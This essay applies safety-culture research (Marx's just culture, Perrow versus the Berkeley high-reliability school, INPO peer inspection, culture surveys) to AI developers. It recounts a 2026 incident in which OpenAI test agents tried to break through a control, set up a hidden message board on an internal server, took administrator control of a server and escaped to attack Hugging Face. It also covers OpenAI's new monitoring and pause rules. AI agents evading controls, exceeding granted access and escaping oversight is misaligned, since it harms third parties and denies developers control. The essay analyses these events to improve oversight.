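People hide their mistakes if every mistake brings punishment. But an organisation that never punishes anyone can't deal with someone who knowingly endangers others. A just culture judges people by what they knew and chose to do, whatever the outcome. A widely used version by David Marx, an American safety consultant, distinguishes between honest error, risky behaviour by someone who doesn't recognise the risk or wrongly thinks it justified, and recklessness.

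Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has to finish testing several hundred agents by morning, but a monitor keeps pausing the test. During the night, something the engineer does turns the monitor off, and an agent breaks into another company's system.

| What the engineer did | Kind of behaviour | Fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a routine script without knowing that it also disabled the monitor | Honest error | Support the engineer and fix the script |
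| Disabled the monitor on purpose, believing its alarms were false, as colleagues often did before deadlines | Risky behaviour | Coach the team, reduce the false alarms and review how the manager sets deadlines |
| Saw that an alarm was real, disabled the monitor anyway and deleted the record | Recklessness | Discipline the engineer |

The case in the middle row is probably the most common and the hardest to judge. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether others with the same skills would have done the same in that position. If most would have, punishing one engineer won't stop another from doing the same thing. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on safety rules in AI organisations, warns that people learn to tune out rules that seem pointless. It suggests separating the rules that matter from those meant to protect the organisation from blame.

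The engineer should get the same response even if the agents did nothing wrong all night. Managers find this difficult because a shortcut that works looks efficient. A manager who set an impossible deadline also has an interest in calling the engineer reckless, so someone outside the team should make the decision.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some researchers doubt that good habits can prevent disasters in the most complex systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this view after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows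 the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless alone can then combine into a large one. Extra safety devices may make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. Staff there treated small failures as warnings, trained constantly and kept backups. In an emergency, the person who knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could halt flight operations.

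Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of a dangerous system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. But the Berkeley researchers had seen crews switch between improvising and following orders as conditions changed.

Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favour the Berkeley view. But Sagan found many near misses, some partly caused by safety measures, and found that the organisations involved had learned little from them. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's supporters can count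 any accident as confirmation, while his critics can say that the organisation involved wasn't highly reliable.

Large groups of AI agents have a lot of interactive complexity. Before the attack on Hugging Face, 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, so 719,400 pairs of agents could influence each other. One of OpenAI's controls also failed in the way Perrow describes. An internal server supplied the agents with software so that they wouldn't need to contact the public internet, but they turned it into both their message board and their way out.

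The coupling was looser than the agents' speed suggests, though. They acted within seconds, but about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack. Staff had time to intervene, so the Berkeley research explains this failure better than Perrow's theory does. Perrow's theory could become the better explanation if companies let agents run payment systems or power grids, where a mistake can spread before anyone reads an alert.

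Perrow's theory predicts serious failures in such systems even at well-run companies, and its remedy is to change the system, for example by cutting connections between agents or not using agents in it at all. The Berkeley research predicts fewer failures at companies that stop and investigate small ones. A developer can act on both by making agents pause for approval at set points, which gives alert staff time to use their judgement.

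### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

Three Mile Island also led American nuclear companies to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. They had realised that they were "hostages of each other", because an accident at one company could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes the phrase from Joseph Rees's book on the institute.

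INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the system works:

1. A team from INPO visits a plant and compares its work with standards that often exceed the legal requirements. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.
2. The plant's owner receives a report and a numerical rating, both confidential. The team also discusses the plant's safety culture with the owner's chief executive.
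3. INPO checks that the plant has corrected its weaknesses.
4. If the company doesn't respond, INPO takes the matter to its chief executive and then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.

By 2007, INPO had never had to suspend a member. Suspension would make it hard for a company to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members. The insurer also reads INPO's reports, and Trout notes that the reports influence premiums.

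Chief executives also respond to one another's opinions. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO showed them how all their plants had scored. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of one power company calls chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. INPO could also back up peer pressure with government power. Trout, citing Rees, recounts that INPO once got a company's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

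In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had also fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

These are INPO's own figures, and every American nuclear operator had joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's trade body, NEI, also credits a strong regulator and the companies' own efforts. INPO's inspections didn't prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed this partly on the plant's weak safety culture.

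Critics feared that the regulator would leave too much to INPO. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an official who complained in 1987 that the regulator had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Congress's auditor, the GAO, found no evidence that the regulator was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the regulator had sometimes not issued a warning because INPO had already issued one.

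### Whether AI companies share a fate

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action. Trout expects a disaster at one AI company would similarly damage them all. But each company gains customers by moving fast, while its competitors would bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation. Each therefore has a reason to leave safety precautions to the others.

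This temptation is stronger in AI than it was in nuclear power. In 1979, most American power companies had local monopolies, so a cautious company didn't lose its customers to a careless one. AI companies can lose business within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

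AI companies also lack the institutions that gave INPO its power. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that insurers have no trusted outside way to judge catastrophic AI risks. The companies' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, according to Lawfare.

The leaders of some AI companies seem to recognise part of the problem. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each called for independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagreed on how much power the US federal government should have.

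Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the leading developers to jointly own a mutual insurer and buy their catastrophe cover from it. Members could then vote on one another's safety standards and would share the cost of accidents caused by one another's carelessness. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that members would have to pay in advance for this to make them monitor one another. From 1975, American reactor owners were liable for part of the cost of an accident at any plant, but would be charged only after it happened. They set up no effective system to inspect one another until after the Three Mile Island accident.

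### What culture surveys can predict

Organisations usually measure safety culture through anonymous staff surveys, asking, for example, whether people can report a mistake without fear. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, notes that safety culture has no universal definition or model. Scores from different surveys are therefore hard to compare.

Higher scores on safety culture surveys tend to go with better outcomes. Mardon and colleagues (2010) compared 15 survey measures with the rate of complications in 179 American hospitals. Seven of the measures had a statistically significant link to fewer complications, with standardised coefficients from −0.15 to −0.41. For the measure with the strongest link, a hospital one standard deviation above average tended to have a complication rate 0.41 standard deviations below average. Christian and colleagues (2009) combined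 studies from many industries and found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate (its members' shared view of how seriously the organisation takes safety) and its accidents and injuries. This correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries between groups.

It matters who answers a safety climate survey. Singer and colleagues (2009) studied 91 hospitals and found fewer complications where front-line staff rated the safety climate highly, but senior managers' ratings didn't predict complications.

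These studies don't prove that a better culture prevents harm. Beus and colleagues (2010) reviewed earlier research and found that injuries predicted a poor safety climate better than a poor climate predicted injuries, perhaps because people lose confidence after an accident. Culture programmes have had mixed results. Intensive care units in Michigan sharply reduced bloodstream infections after adopting a checklist and a programme to improve safety culture. When English hospitals tried a similar approach, infections were also falling in units that hadn't started yet, so much of the improvement may have had other causes.

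The number of incident reports is an even less reliable measure of safety culture. Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with more open leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because staff were more willing to admit them. A company that improves its safety culture should expect reported incidents to rise at first.

There are too few frontier AI companies for a study like Mardon and colleagues', but a large developer could compare its own teams, for instance by checking whether those with better survey scores stop a suspicious test sooner.

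### Why the culture is hard to build in AI

David Manheim's paper *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, summarised in *Safety culture for AI is important*, argues that audits and standards turn into box-ticking if people don't care about safety. Manheim lists several obstacles to a safety culture in AI. Researchers disagree about what the risks are. Many of the risks are rare, in the future or borne by other people, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash. The field also inherited its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the dangers of their work, and from start-ups that wanted to "move fast and break things". Checklists and drills, which keep people mindful of safety in other fields, don't fit most AI risks.

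Manheim recommends that companies look for future risks systematically, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and bring in auditors. These measures would need leaders' support to work. The incidents of 2026 have reduced one obstacle by giving developers real escapes to rehearse. Just as hospitals routinely practise for cardiac arrests, a team can practise noticing and stopping agents that have reached the internet.

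### What OpenAI's staff noticed and what changed

The first warning signs at OpenAI were small. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training was given a task it could not complete without internet access. It kept trying for a long time and attempted to break through a control. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes. The notes grew into the message board that staff noticed in May and again in June, when they let the test continue. After the outage in early July, staff also found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

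OpenAI's staff were therefore able to notice and investigate problems. The failure came afterwards, when news of the message board didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage and tests continued by default. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that OpenAI had "continued business as usual" despite the red flags. The outside inquiry had agreed not to examine this.

Under the changes OpenAI made in response, automated monitors that read the models' reasoning should now alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are allowed to end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who decides whether to restart.

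Under these rules, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to continue the test instead of a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and a day is much less time than the weeks that staff actually had. The rules will also work only if managers accept false alarms. Otherwise, engineers will start disabling monitors before deadlines.

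OpenAI did make some sacrifices. Besides shutting down the main model involved in the attack, in August it slowed the release of Astra, its next major model, over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the incident. This could be consistent with a good safety culture if the new controls were already working, but outsiders can't tell whether they were.

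### What employees say about their companies

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, but that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

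In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

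OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen mostly anonymous sources can't show how many of their colleagues agree, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Singer and colleagues' hospital study is a reason to take their accounts seriously, because it found that the views of front-line staff predicted harm when managers' views did not. Marks's account also suggests that executives may understand the danger and still feel unable to stop while their competitors continue.

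Anthropic's researchers could criticise their employer's situation under their own names, which is a good sign that staff are willing to report problems. It is weaker evidence of whether safety has priority. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (*AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Entrepreneur, 2026).

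### Telling practice from publicity

The IAEA's advisers expected every organisation to respond to their description of safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so they asked for tangible evidence. For an AI developer, the most convincing evidence would be records of decisions that delayed work or cost money.

| What a company might announce | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
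| Anyone can stop a dangerous test | Tests that staff stopped, including for false alarms, and how managers treated those staff afterwards |
| Leaders want to hear bad news | Time from the first warning to a decision by someone with the power to stop the work |
| Safety comes before deadlines | Training runs and releases that the company delayed, for how long and on whose advice |
| We learn from near misses | Repairs completed after near misses, and tests showing that they worked |

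False alarms are particularly informative. If a developer has never stopped a test over a false alarm, its staff are probably waiting until they are certain before they stop one, and by then agents may already have escaped.

An outside inspector should choose which cases to review from a company's full records, because the company could pick flattering examples, and should interview junior staff without their managers present. Inspectors could also stage an alert without warning the on-call team and time the response. The detailed results could stay confidential, as those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do, but the public would need to know at least the response times and the number of unfixed weaknesses.

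Hospitals that use AI can run similar tests. In a training exercise, a hospital could give the night shift a fictional patient who looks very ill but has a low score from the triage model. It could then check whether anyone questioned the score, and whether the day shift and the supplier had heard about the problem by morning.
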